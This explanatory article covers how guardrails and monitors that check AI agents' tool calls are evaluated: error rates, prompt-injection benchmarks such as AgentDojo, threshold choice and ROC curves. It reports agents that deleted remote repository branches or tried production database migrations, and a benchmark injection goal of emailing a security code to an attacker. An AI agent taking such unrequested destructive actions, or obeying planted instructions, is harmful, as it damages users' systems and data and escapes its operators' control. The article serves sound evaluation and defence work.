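# Reporting the trade-off between safety and utility in agent guardrails

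## What does an agent guardrail decide, and what do its safety and completion figures count?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, rather than only writing a reply. The model receives a request and a list of tools, which are functions it may run, such as reading a file, sending an email, booking a hotel or executing a shell command. It proposes a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus the arguments to run it with. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes its next call based on everything so far. One complete pass through this loop, from the request to the final step, is a run, which many papers call a "trajectory".

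Some tool calls do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the safety check in its coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to run migrations against a production database. These agents were overeager, and no attacker was involved. Harm can also come from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

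An agent guardrail is a component outside the agent's own reasoning that checks a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents one such component, distinguishes these external verifiers from safety training, which changes the agent itself; sandboxes, which limit where actions can run; and content moderators, which classify text without assessing what a command would do to the machine. A guardrail can err by letting an unsafe action through or by stopping a safe one, and its strictness is usually adjustable. Reports therefore tend to give separate figures for safety and usefulness.

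### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches some of them and issues a delete command. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run under fixed allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect them later through version control. Deleting remote branches fits neither exemption, so the command goes to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose or the tools' outputs. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking.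 A slower stage reasons through the same material only if the first stage flags the command.

Anthropic explains that the classifier should block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent then receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

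OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead has its check at the boundary of a sandbox, which it needs approval to cross. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers those approval requests in the user's place. An approved action runs. After a denial, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask. In both products, many actions never reach the reviewing model, so "the share of actions blocked" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the total includes those actions.

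### Verdicts, scores and three-way answers

The simplest guardrails are rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a short script that returns "deny" whenever a shell command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use a much more elaborate check in *LEANGUARD*. They write the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test every proposed call against it, including conditions on what the agent did earlier in the run. The output still shows only whether the call breaks the policy, not how close the decision was.

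Guardrails that learn from examples often base their verdict on a numerical score. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes a score between 0 and 1 for the danger of the current action, and a fused score that also includes risk building up over the run. The guardrail blocks the action if the danger score reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if the fused score reaches another threshold and lets it pass if not.

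A language model that answers in words can supply a score too, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer before it prints one. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, use this directly. Their guardrail chooses among EXECUTE, ASK and REFUSE, with probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$. If $p_R$ is the largest (or ties for it), the guardrail refuses. Otherwise it computes

$$q = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

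and executes the action if $q$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, or else asks the user. Take an action with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Here $q$ is about 0.67, so the action runs when $\tau = 0.5$ and goes to a person when $\tau = 0.8$. Only someone with access to the probabilities can make that adjustment; a customer who receives just the printed word cannot.

A guardrail that can give three answers does not always have three different effects on the action. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail replies Pass, Block or Corrective Feedback, and a person gets an alert only once the agent has used up its retries. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, uses the labels "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe", but the last two both stop the action and send feedback to the agent. The simplest way to count errors is by whether the guardrail let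 the action run or stopped it, with a referral to a person counted as a stop.

### Single actions and whole runs

Guardrails also differ in what they judge. The two common jobs are checking an action before it runs and auditing a completed run, and *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to do both. To check an action, the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier actions and their results, and the candidate action. For an audit, it receives the completed run.

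The label changes with the unit. *AgentDoG* (2026), which judges whole runs, defines a run as unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe:

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists\, i:\ \text{Unsafe}(t_i).$$

A single unsafe step makes a nine-step run unsafe, even if the final answer is harmless. An action can also look safe when viewed without the steps before it. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation is routine, but together they leak a confidential document, and a guardrail that looks only at the last call has little evidence of the leak.

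Guardrails also differ in timing. *PASTABench* (2026) points out that a verdict on a finished run comes too late to prevent anything. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, accordingly assigns checks after execution to debugging, audit and recovery. High accuracy on completed runs is evidence that a model can recognize trouble in a log, which is a weaker ability than stopping it.

### A log of 1,000 actions

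Imagine that a guardrail has reviewed 1,000 proposed actions, and that careful people have since labeled each one. Twenty were unsafe. The guardrail stopped 16 of those, along with 49 of the 980 safe actions. A table of this kind is a confusion matrix:

| | Guardrail stopped it | Guardrail let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 16 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
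| Safe action | 49 (false positives, FP) | 931 (true negatives, TN) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means that the guardrail raised an alarm. Every usual rate is one cell, or one total, divided by another total:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{TP+FN}{\text{all actions}} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{16}{20} = 80\%$$

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%$$

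$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{49}{980} = 5\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{16}{65} \approx 25\%$$

The detection rate is also called recall. Many papers report the miss rate as the false-negative rate and the false-block rate as the false-positive rate. Accuracy and F1 are also common summaries. Accuracy is the share of all actions that the guardrail got right, here 947 of 1,000. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) = 32/85$, or about 0.38.

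The detection, miss and false-block rates each stay within one row of the table. Precision mixes the rows, and for that reason it moves with the base rate. Write $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-block rate and $b$ for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}.$$

ATBench, the test set that *AgentDoG* uses, has 250 unsafe runs and 250 safe ones. A guardrail with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-block rate would have a precision (the share of alarms that are justified) of about 94% on a set with that balance, compared with roughly 25% in the invented log.

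Because the miss rate and the false-block rate come from different rows, a developer can measure them on different data. For auto mode, Anthropic measures false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and, separately, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. Using separate data is a sensible way to get enough unsafe cases to count, but it doesn't give the base rate of unsafe actions, which is needed to work out what share of alarms in daily use would be justified.

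When a guardrail can execute an action, ask the user or refuse, its decisions need to be compared with the correct ones in a three-by-three table to keep asking and refusing distinct. Chen and colleagues report three rates from their table. Refuse-recall is the share of actions the guardrail refuses among those it should refuse. The over-ask rate is the share it sends to the user among those it should execute, and the under-ask rate is the share it executes among those it should ask about. None of these rates counts refusals of actions that should have been executed, though such refusals lower overall accuracy.

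### What compliance and completion figures count

The same log can give several correct safety figures, so a reader who sees "96% safe" needs to know what the percentage counts. Suppose the 1,000 actions came from 100 runs of ten actions each, and no person later approved any of the 16 unsafe actions that the guardrail stopped, so only four unsafe actions ran. The share of runs with no violation is 96% if those four actions were in different runs, and 99% if they were all in the same run. In both cases, 99.6% of proposed actions did not lead to a violation, and the miss rate is 20% because four of the 20 unsafe actions ran.

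A compliance figure is a single number for safety, such as the share of runs without a policy violation. A completion figure is a single number for usefulness, usually the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished. The completion figure can't be calculated from the confusion matrix, because an agent may recover from a false block or fail a task for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. A single report can use several denominators. Anthropic's announcement making auto mode the default gives percentages of permission prompts, of dangerous commands shown to paid testers, of sessions flagged for review and of prompt-injection attempts.

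Benchmarks for agents fix these denominators by definition. AgentDojo, a widely used test of resistance to prompt injection, puts an agent in simulated workplace, Slack, travel and banking environments. A user task is a legitimate request ("How many appointments do I have today?"). An injection task is an attacker's goal ("Send the Facebook security code to" an address the attacker controls), which the benchmark hides in data that the agent will read. A pair of the two is a security case. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, define three measures:

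- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user task correctly and without adversarial side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Short programs make these judgments. For a user task, a yes-or-no function checks whether the agent completed it, based on the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after the run. A similar function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Neither function gives partial credit. One injection task requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, so an agent that does only one of these is scored as having resisted the attack.

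The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in its environment: 40 × 6 for the workplace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. Banking therefore supplies 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the security cases. An agent that ignored every attack, failed every banking task and solved all the others would score about 84% on benign utility but 77% on utility under attack, only because banking has more weight in the second figure.

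The attack success rate differs from the guardrail's miss rate because it is a share of all attack cases, including those where the agent ignored the attack and the guardrail had nothing to stop. Suppose the agent falls for the injection and proposes the attacker's action in 100 of the 629 cases, and the guardrail lets 20 of those actions through to completion. The guardrail's miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, while the attack success rate is 20 out of 629, or about 3%.

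The two measures under attack, utility and attack success, don't have to add up to 100%. A run counts toward neither if the agent completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's. If it completes both, the run counts toward attack success but, by the original definition, not toward utility. The later paper *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes utility under attack as the percentage of instances in which the user task was completed, without mentioning side effects. Taken literally, that description would let the same run count toward both measures.

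ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work in a web browser, folds safety and completion into one number. It has 375 tasks in business software and attaches 3,057 policy instances to them. A policy might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, or to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public. For each task $t$, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, record whether the agent finished ($C_t$ is 1 or 0) and how many violations $V_d^t$ it committed in each of six policy categories $d$. The completion rate is the average of $C_t$. Completion under policy credits a task only if the agent finished it with no violations at all:

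$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_d^t = 0\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and finishes 60, 12 of them with a violation. Of the 40 it leaves unfinished, 18 also contain a violation. Its completion rate is 60% and its completion under policy is 48%. The share of runs without a violation is 70%, because it also includes the 22 unfinished runs that had none. Levy and colleagues also define a looser variant of completion under policy, which counts a task if the agent passes at least one of its success checks without any violations. Their risk ratio divides the violations in one category by the number of policies in that category. The benchmark has 322 policies on user consent, so 32 consent violations would give a ratio of about 0.1, regardless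 of how many tasks they occurred in.

AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench were built to score agents, so with a guardrail added, their figures measure the agent and guardrail together. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep the underlying agent the same and change only the guardrail. They report attack success rate and benign utility on AgentDojo, and a malicious-behavior score and benign-task completion on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests.

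## How can one pair of numbers make a worse guardrail look better?

Zheng and colleagues keep the agent fixed and change only the guardrail, which removes one source of confusion. But each guardrail still runs at some threshold, and its published safety and usefulness figures apply to that threshold. A developer can raise the safety figure of a poor guardrail by making it stricter. A reader can't tell from one pair of figures how much of the safety figure comes from strictness and how much from the guardrail's ability to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

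### A stricter guardrail and a better one

Imagine two guardrails, A and B, that give each proposed action a danger score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Under both, the scores of safe actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unsafe actions have the same spread but a higher mean, which is 2 under A and 1.5 under B. A is therefore better at telling the two groups apart. Write $\mu$ for the mean score of unsafe actions, $\tau$ for the threshold and $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Then

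$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(\mu - \tau), \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \Phi(-\tau).$$

Suppose A's developer wants few interruptions and sets the threshold at 1.645. A then catches 63.9% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. B's developer sets the threshold at 0.5, so B catches 84.1% and wrongly blocks 30.9%. If only the detection rates were announced, B would look better by 20 percentage points. Adding the false-block rates helps, but it doesn't show which guardrail is better, since each is better on one figure. A buyer who cares mostly about safety might still choose B.

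That would be a mistake, because A catches more unsafe actions than B at any given false-block rate. The false-block rate doesn't depend on $\mu$, and $\Phi(2-\tau)$ is larger than $\Phi(1.5-\tau)$ at every threshold. At a 5% false-block rate, B catches only 44.2% of unsafe actions. At 30.9%, A catches 93.3%, compared with 84.1% for B. With a threshold of 1.0, A would match B's 84.1% while blocking 15.9% of safe actions, about half as many as B. In a log of 1,000 actions with 20 unsafe ones, B at its published setting would stop about 17 of the 20 and block 302 safe actions. A would stop about 19 with the same number of false blocks.

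Blocking everything and allowing everything are useful reference points that need no model. The first gives a detection rate and a false-block rate of 100%, and the second gives 0% for both. Any guardrail with an adjustable threshold can get close to either, so a safety figure near 100% means little until the reader knows how much legitimate work the guardrail allowed. In the LEANGUARD tests, Sankar and colleagues report 0.0% attack success in domains where tasks require the agent to change data. They ran the guardrail read-only there, which also stops legitimate changes, and overall success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, so they call the 0.0% an upper bound on protection.

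Two guardrails in a larger comparison were in roughly B's position. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on 4,033 recorded runs. Its attack success rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail did not step in soon enough to prevent the harm. ShieldAgent (4.7%) and AgentDoG (8.2%) had the lowest rates, but they flagged 65.3% and 58.7% of the safe runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model working from a monitoring prompt, had an attack success rate of 18.0% and flagged 17.5% of safe runs. A table sorted by attack success alone would rank it below both. The test put AgentDoG at a disadvantage, however, because AgentDoG is a judge of whole runs, and *STEPSAFE* gave it unfinished ones and counted a run as flagged if any step raised an alarm.

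When one of the systems has an adjustable threshold, a researcher can set it to match the other's false-positive rate and then compare detection rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) does this for biosecurity screening, comparing language models with a gate that scores sequences. Under one reading of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 83.2% of hazards with a false-positive rate of 37.6%. At that rate, the gate caught 99.8%. The paper gives this result little weight, because almost any reasonable gate catches nearly everything when it is allowed to block over a third of harmless cases. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28.1% and the gate caught 92.1%, a much wider gap, but only five harmless cases determine that point.

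### The prices inside F1, accuracy and Youden's J

A composite score seems to solve the problem by turning the pair into one number. It does so by fixing how many false blocks are as bad as one miss, usually without saying so. With $d$, $f$ and $b$ again for the detection, false-block and base rates, the three common composites are

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,d + (1-b)(1-f),$$

$$J = d - f,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2bd}{b + bd + (1-b)f}.$$

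$J$ is Youden's index, a measure from medical testing. The expression for F1 is a rearrangement of one in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). Applied to the two guardrails at their published settings, and to the two trivial ones, the formulas give:

| | A at 1.645 | B at 0.5 | Block everything | Allow everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 63.9% | 84.1% | 100% | 0% |
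| False-block rate | 5.0% | 30.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Youden's J | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, half of actions unsafe | 79.4% | 76.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 10% unsafe | 91.9% | 70.6% | 10% | 90% |
| F1, half unsafe | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1, 10% unsafe | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |

When half the actions are unsafe, B has the higher F1, while A has the higher accuracy and J. A scores higher on all three when 10% are unsafe. Only the mix of test cases differs between those rows; the guardrails are the same. B has the higher F1 only when more than about 43% of the actions are unsafe, so A has the higher F1 on any realistic mix.

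Accuracy counts one miss the same as one false block, which makes little sense if the miss deletes a production database and the false block wastes a minute. It also makes permissive guardrails look better than they are when unsafe actions are rare. If 2% of actions are unsafe, a guardrail that allows everything is 98% accurate, while A is 94.4% accurate.

Youden's J gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the weight of a single miss depends on the base rate $b$. One miss counts as much as $(1-b)/b$ false blocks, which is 1 on balanced data, 9 at a 10% base rate and 49 at 2%. Gu and colleagues, who use J as their main summary, describe it as weighing a missed violation and a false alarm equally whatever the class balance, but this is true only of percentage points in the two rates. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made the same point about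 medical tests, where doctors often use J to choose a cutoff. He doubted that a doctor's view of a missed disease should change with how common the disease is. But he also thought that J could suit a screening program for a rare disease, since a false alarm there leads only to an appointment. A guardrail is in a similar position if its alarm only sends the action to a slower second check.

The relative weight F1 gives to misses and false blocks is harder to see because it depends on the guardrail. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. A threshold of $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false block, because that ratio makes blocking and allowing equally good at a probability of $t$. A developer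 who tunes for F1 therefore treats a miss as $(2-F)/F$ times as bad as a false block, where $F$ is the best F1 the guardrail can reach. That ratio is 1.5 for a guardrail with a best F1 of 0.8 and 4 for one with a best F1 of 0.4, so the worse guardrail gets a lower threshold for blocking. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier that gives every case the same score maximizes F1 by flagging all of them. On balanced data, blocking everything gives an F1 of 0.67, as the table shows.

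Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) make a related criticism in *A Review of the F-Measure* by rewriting F1 as a weighted average of detection rate and precision. The weight on the detection rate is $P/(P+d)$, where $P$ is precision and $d$ is the detection rate, so it depends on the results being graded. On balanced data, the weight is 59% for A and 47% for B, so F1 measures the two guardrails by different standards.

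Tuning explains the rest of B's narrow F1 win. B's threshold of 0.5 is close to the value of about 0.46 that maximizes its F1 on balanced data. A's threshold instead keeps false blocks at 5%. If A's developer also tuned for F1, A's threshold would drop to about 0.84 and its F1 would rise to 0.84, well above B's maximum.

### How a favorable setting gets chosen

Some of this is deliberate, but much of it comes from ordinary habits in running experiments.

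The most familiar way to make a guardrail look better than it is is to choose the threshold on the same data that supplies the published result. The threshold then fits chance patterns in that data, and the result comes out too high. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) by drawing thousands of simulated studies from the pooled records of 44,503 people. In each study, they took the cutoff with the highest J and calculated its accuracy on the same participants. This overstated the detection rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people and 1.8 points in studies of 1,000. About one person in ten had major depression, so these studies had roughly 10 and 100 positive cases. A developer who tuned a threshold on 52 positive cases, the number of real overeager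 actions in Anthropic's set, might overstate the guardrail's detection rate by a few points.

Agent researchers choose thresholds with varying care. Chen and colleagues chose their named settings for SAFETY SENTRY by sweeping the threshold on the test set, then repeated the analysis with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. The guardrail became slightly more permissive, but the conclusions held. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, uses one threshold for every dataset, which rules out picking a favorable threshold for each one.

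A guardrail that is a language model working from a prompt still offers this freedom, even without a numerical threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried four wordings of a judge's prompt on 10,054 inputs. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false positive rate. A developer could try all four wordings and publish the one that looks best. The wording probably changed more than strictness, because on the bell curves of the A and B example, the unsafe curve would need a mean of about 1.0 to give the first result and about 2.4 to give the second.

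A second problem is that researchers comparing products often tune their own method and leave the others at their defaults. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, tuned the thresholds of its in-house models on validation data but left the outside detectors at 0.5. The paper warns that differences between the two groups may reflect threshold placement, and it limits its claims to comparisons within each group. It also applied the tuning rule to the outside detectors. For one from the company ProtectAI, the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.002 and F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.929, still below the best in-house model's 0.988, so the default threshold accounted for only a small part of that gap.

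The choice of threshold can account for large differences in reported scores. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the outputs of agents' tools. At its default threshold, a detector called PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the injections in AgentDojo and raised false alarms on 20% of benign outputs. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught only 2.1% of the injections. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Liu set these thresholds on the same benign outputs used for the test and acknowledges that this favors the detectors. Because it favors all of them, it should affect their absolute scores more than the 80-point gap between these two.

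Gu and colleagues say that a single operating point can't separate a better monitor from one that trades usefulness for prevention, so they trained a second, more permissive version of their guardrail, STEPSAFE. Zheng and colleagues' StepGuard had an attack success rate of 32.7% and left 78.5% of safe runs unflagged. The default STEPSAFE had figures of 27.6% and 80.0%, and the permissive version 32.4% and 84.3%, so both versions beat StepGuard on both measures. However, StepGuard was tested at only one setting, so the comparison doesn't rule out that it would outperform STEPSAFE at a stricter or looser one.

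*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, a study of early-warning detectors outside agent safety, describes the general problem that detectors can look competitive "simply by spending false alarms differently". To address this, it accepts only settings with a false-positive rate between 3% and 7%.

A third way to make a guardrail look better is to take the safety figure from one configuration and the usefulness figure from another. The results in *CT0* (2026), which tested three guards on AgentDojo, show why this could be tempting. Without a guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs and the agent finished 23 of 32 benign tasks. The first guard reduced successful attacks to 4, but the agent finished only 13 benign tasks. With the second, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent finished 22 benign tasks. The third, a fixed set of text patterns,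 stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. A summary reporting "no successful attacks, 22 of 32 tasks completed" would combine the third guard's safety figure with the second guard's usefulness figure, although no guard tested achieved both. *CT0* reports the figures for each guard and warns that low attack success alone hides lost utility.

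Figures can also be mixed across domains. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests for a telecom company, benign success barely changed (75.3% before, 75.1% after), while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Telecom tasks rarely need the agent to change data, so the guardrail had little legitimate work to block. Quoting the telecom benign success rate beside the 0.0% attack success from other domains would hide the drop in benign success to 12.5% elsewhere.

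Sometimes a published pair matches no configuration of the guardrail because of a programming choice. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 published operating points for guardrails based on text similarity. The original code had estimated error rates by linear interpolation between measured thresholds instead of counting decisions at the stated threshold. One simple rule had a reported false-positive rate of 50%, but counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. The error made the guardrail look far worse than it was, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to oversell it.

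Finally, the usefulness figure depends on which legitimate tasks are in the test. At its default setting, ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's study, but 30.1% of benign tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A developer who tested only on web pages could honestly report almost no false alarms, yet the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks on AgentDojo. *PIDS-Bench* found a similar gap for its best in-house model, which wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts and 38% of benign prompts about security. The security prompts are a stress test, so the 38% doesn't predict the false alarm rate in everyday use any better than the 1.2% does.

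Tasks that are too hard can also hide how much a guardrail reduces utility. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a computer-use benchmark on which the unguarded agent completes only about 4.4% of tasks, so even a guardrail that blocked everything could lower completion by only about 4.4 points. The paper therefore reports the share of benign tasks that each defense wrongly blocks.

### When one setting is enough

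There are good reasons to report results at a single setting. A product ships at one, and many customers can't or don't change it. For them, B catches 84.1% and blocks 30.9%, and A's performance at another threshold is irrelevant if A's vendor doesn't offer it. *PIDS-Bench* justifies testing outside detectors at their defaults by noting that this is what a practitioner gets by installing them. A leaderboard also has to rank its entries, and two numbers per entry often don't determine an order. Christen and colleagues criticize F1 but accept that it is a useful numerical summary, provided that precision and recall appear beside it.

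This justifies comparing products as sold, with both error rates shown and on cases like the buyer's own. It doesn't support a claim that one method detects danger better than another, which is what researchers usually want to establish. It also doesn't help a customer who can adjust the threshold and is likely to do so after early complaints.

A leaderboard can also rank guardrails without relying on F1 or attack success alone. It can fix a false-block rate and rank guardrails by how much they catch at that rate, which is still one number per entry. The limit needs a reason. *Gate AI* uses 1%, arguing that users who get more false alarms than that start to ignore or bypass the detector. *PromptShield* (2025) similarly doubts that any model provider would accept the 2.9% false-positive rate of a rival detector, which caught 22.8% of attacks at the same default threshold. With a 1% limit,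 A would catch 37% of unsafe actions and B would catch 20%.

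## What does an ROC curve add, and where does the area under it mislead?

Ranking guardrails at a 1% false-block rate compares them at only one setting each. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a guardrail's settings by plotting the detection rate against the false-block rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The name comes from the radar engineers who developed the plot during the Second World War. Medical researchers later adopted it for diagnostic tests.

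### Ten actions, one threshold at a time

Suppose a guardrail has scored ten proposed actions, five of them unsafe. With the threshold above every score, the guardrail blocks nothing, so the curve starts at 0% on both axes. Lowering the threshold to each score in turn blocks one more action. Each blocked unsafe action moves the curve up by a fifth, and each blocked safe action moves it right by a fifth.

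| Threshold | Action it newly blocks | Label | Detection rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Delete the production database | Unsafe | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Email the customer list to an unknown address | Unsafe | 40% | 0% |
| 0.84 | Delete a temporary build folder | Safe | 40% | 20% |
| 0.77 | Install a package the user asked for | Safe | 40% | 40% |
| 0.70 | Overwrite a colleague's branch | Unsafe | 60% | 40% |
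| 0.62 | Post an access key on a public site | Unsafe | 80% | 40% |
| 0.48 | Restart a test server | Safe | 80% | 60% |
| 0.35 | Rename a local branch | Safe | 80% | 80% |
| 0.22 | Create a public link to a confidential file | Unsafe | 100% | 80% |
| 0.08 | Run the test suite | Safe | 100% | 100% |

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it can't show whether an action with a score of 0.9 is dangerous nine times in ten. Adding a hundred copies of each safe action would also leave both columns of rates unchanged, so the curve doesn't depend on the base rate.

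The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1 if every unsafe action scores above every safe one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe action outscores a randomly chosen safe one. To see why, note that each step to the right is one safe action, and that the height of the curve at that step is the share of unsafe actions scoring above it. Averaging those heights over the safe actions gives the area, and it also gives the chance. Going down the table, the five safe actions have 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5 unsafe actions above them, so

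$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2+2+4+4+5}{5 \times 5} = \frac{17}{25} = 0.68.$$

For the bell-curve guardrails A and B, the AUC is 0.92 and 0.86.

If the package installation and the overwritten branch had tied scores, the curve would depend on which one the program listed first. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, avoid this by counting all the cases with the same score before plotting the next point. The curve then moves diagonally across the tie and the pair counts as half a success, which would raise the AUC here to 17.5/25, or 0.70. Ties are common when a guardrail is a language model that grades danger from 1 to 5, since hundreds of actions may share a grade.

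### The convex hull

At a threshold of 0.84, the guardrail in the table catches 40% of unsafe actions and blocks 20% of safe ones. Choosing randomly between two other thresholds catches more unsafe actions at the same false-block rate, without changing the guardrail's scores. For each action, the program flips a coin. On heads it uses a threshold of 0.91, which catches 40% of unsafe actions and blocks no safe ones. On tails it uses 0.62, which catches 80% of unsafe actions and blocks 40% of safe ones. On average, it catches 60% of unsafe actions and blocks 20% of safe ones.

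A weighted coin reaches the other points between the two settings. If the program uses the looser threshold with probability $1-p$ and the stricter one with probability $p$, then

$$d = (1-p)\,d_1 + p\,d_2, \qquad f = (1-p)\,f_1 + p\,f_2,$$

where $d_1, f_1$ are the detection and false-block rates at the looser threshold and $d_2, f_2$ are those at the stricter one. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $(f, d)$ moves along the straight line between them. The two settings may even belong to different guardrails.

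The convex hull of an ROC curve is the shape of a rubber band stretched over the top of it. Here it runs through (0%, 0%), (0%, 40%), (40%, 80%), (80%, 100%) and (100%, 100%), with the false-block rate first in each pair. The area under the hull is 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the curve itself. Provost and Fawcett prove that for any base rate and any weighting of the two errors, some corner of the hull has the lowest expected loss, so a developer can discard every setting below the hull.

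An agent can retry a blocked action, which makes the coin less suitable for a guardrail than for most of Provost and Fawcett's examples, such as picking likely customers from a list. If a fair coin lets the post containing the access key through half the time, an agent that proposes it three times has a 7 in 8 chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could tie the coin to the content of the action, so that an identical command always gets the same answer, but a slightly reworded command might still get a new flip.

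A hull drawn from the same data as the curve also slightly overstates the guardrail's performance. With ten actions, the dips that the hull bridges are probably due to chance. Provost and Fawcett assume very good estimates of both rates and leave open how best to draw confidence bands around a curve.

### Two guardrails with the same area

ROC curves show that one guardrail is better than another only if its curve is nowhere below the other's. Otherwise, which one is better depends on the setting. Provost and Fawcett give an example that applies to guardrails too. Suppose 50 of 100 actions are unsafe. Guardrail C detects a feature that 20 of the unsafe actions and none of the safe ones have. It ranks those 20 as most likely to be unsafe and orders the rest at random. Guardrail D detects a feature of 20 safe actions, ranks those as least likely to be unsafe, and orders the rest at random.

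Guardrails C and D both have an AUC of 0.70. C catches 40% of unsafe actions with no false blocks, and its curve then rises steadily to the top right corner. D's curve rises steadily from the origin and reaches 100% detection at a 60% false-block rate. The curves cross where each guardrail blocks 50 of the 100 actions.

| False-block rate | C's detection rate | D's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
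| 5% | 43% | 8% |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 76% | 100% |

Nobody who needed an agent to get work done would choose D. Yet the two would appear equal in a paper that compared them by AUC, and a slight improvement to D's ordering would give D the higher AUC.

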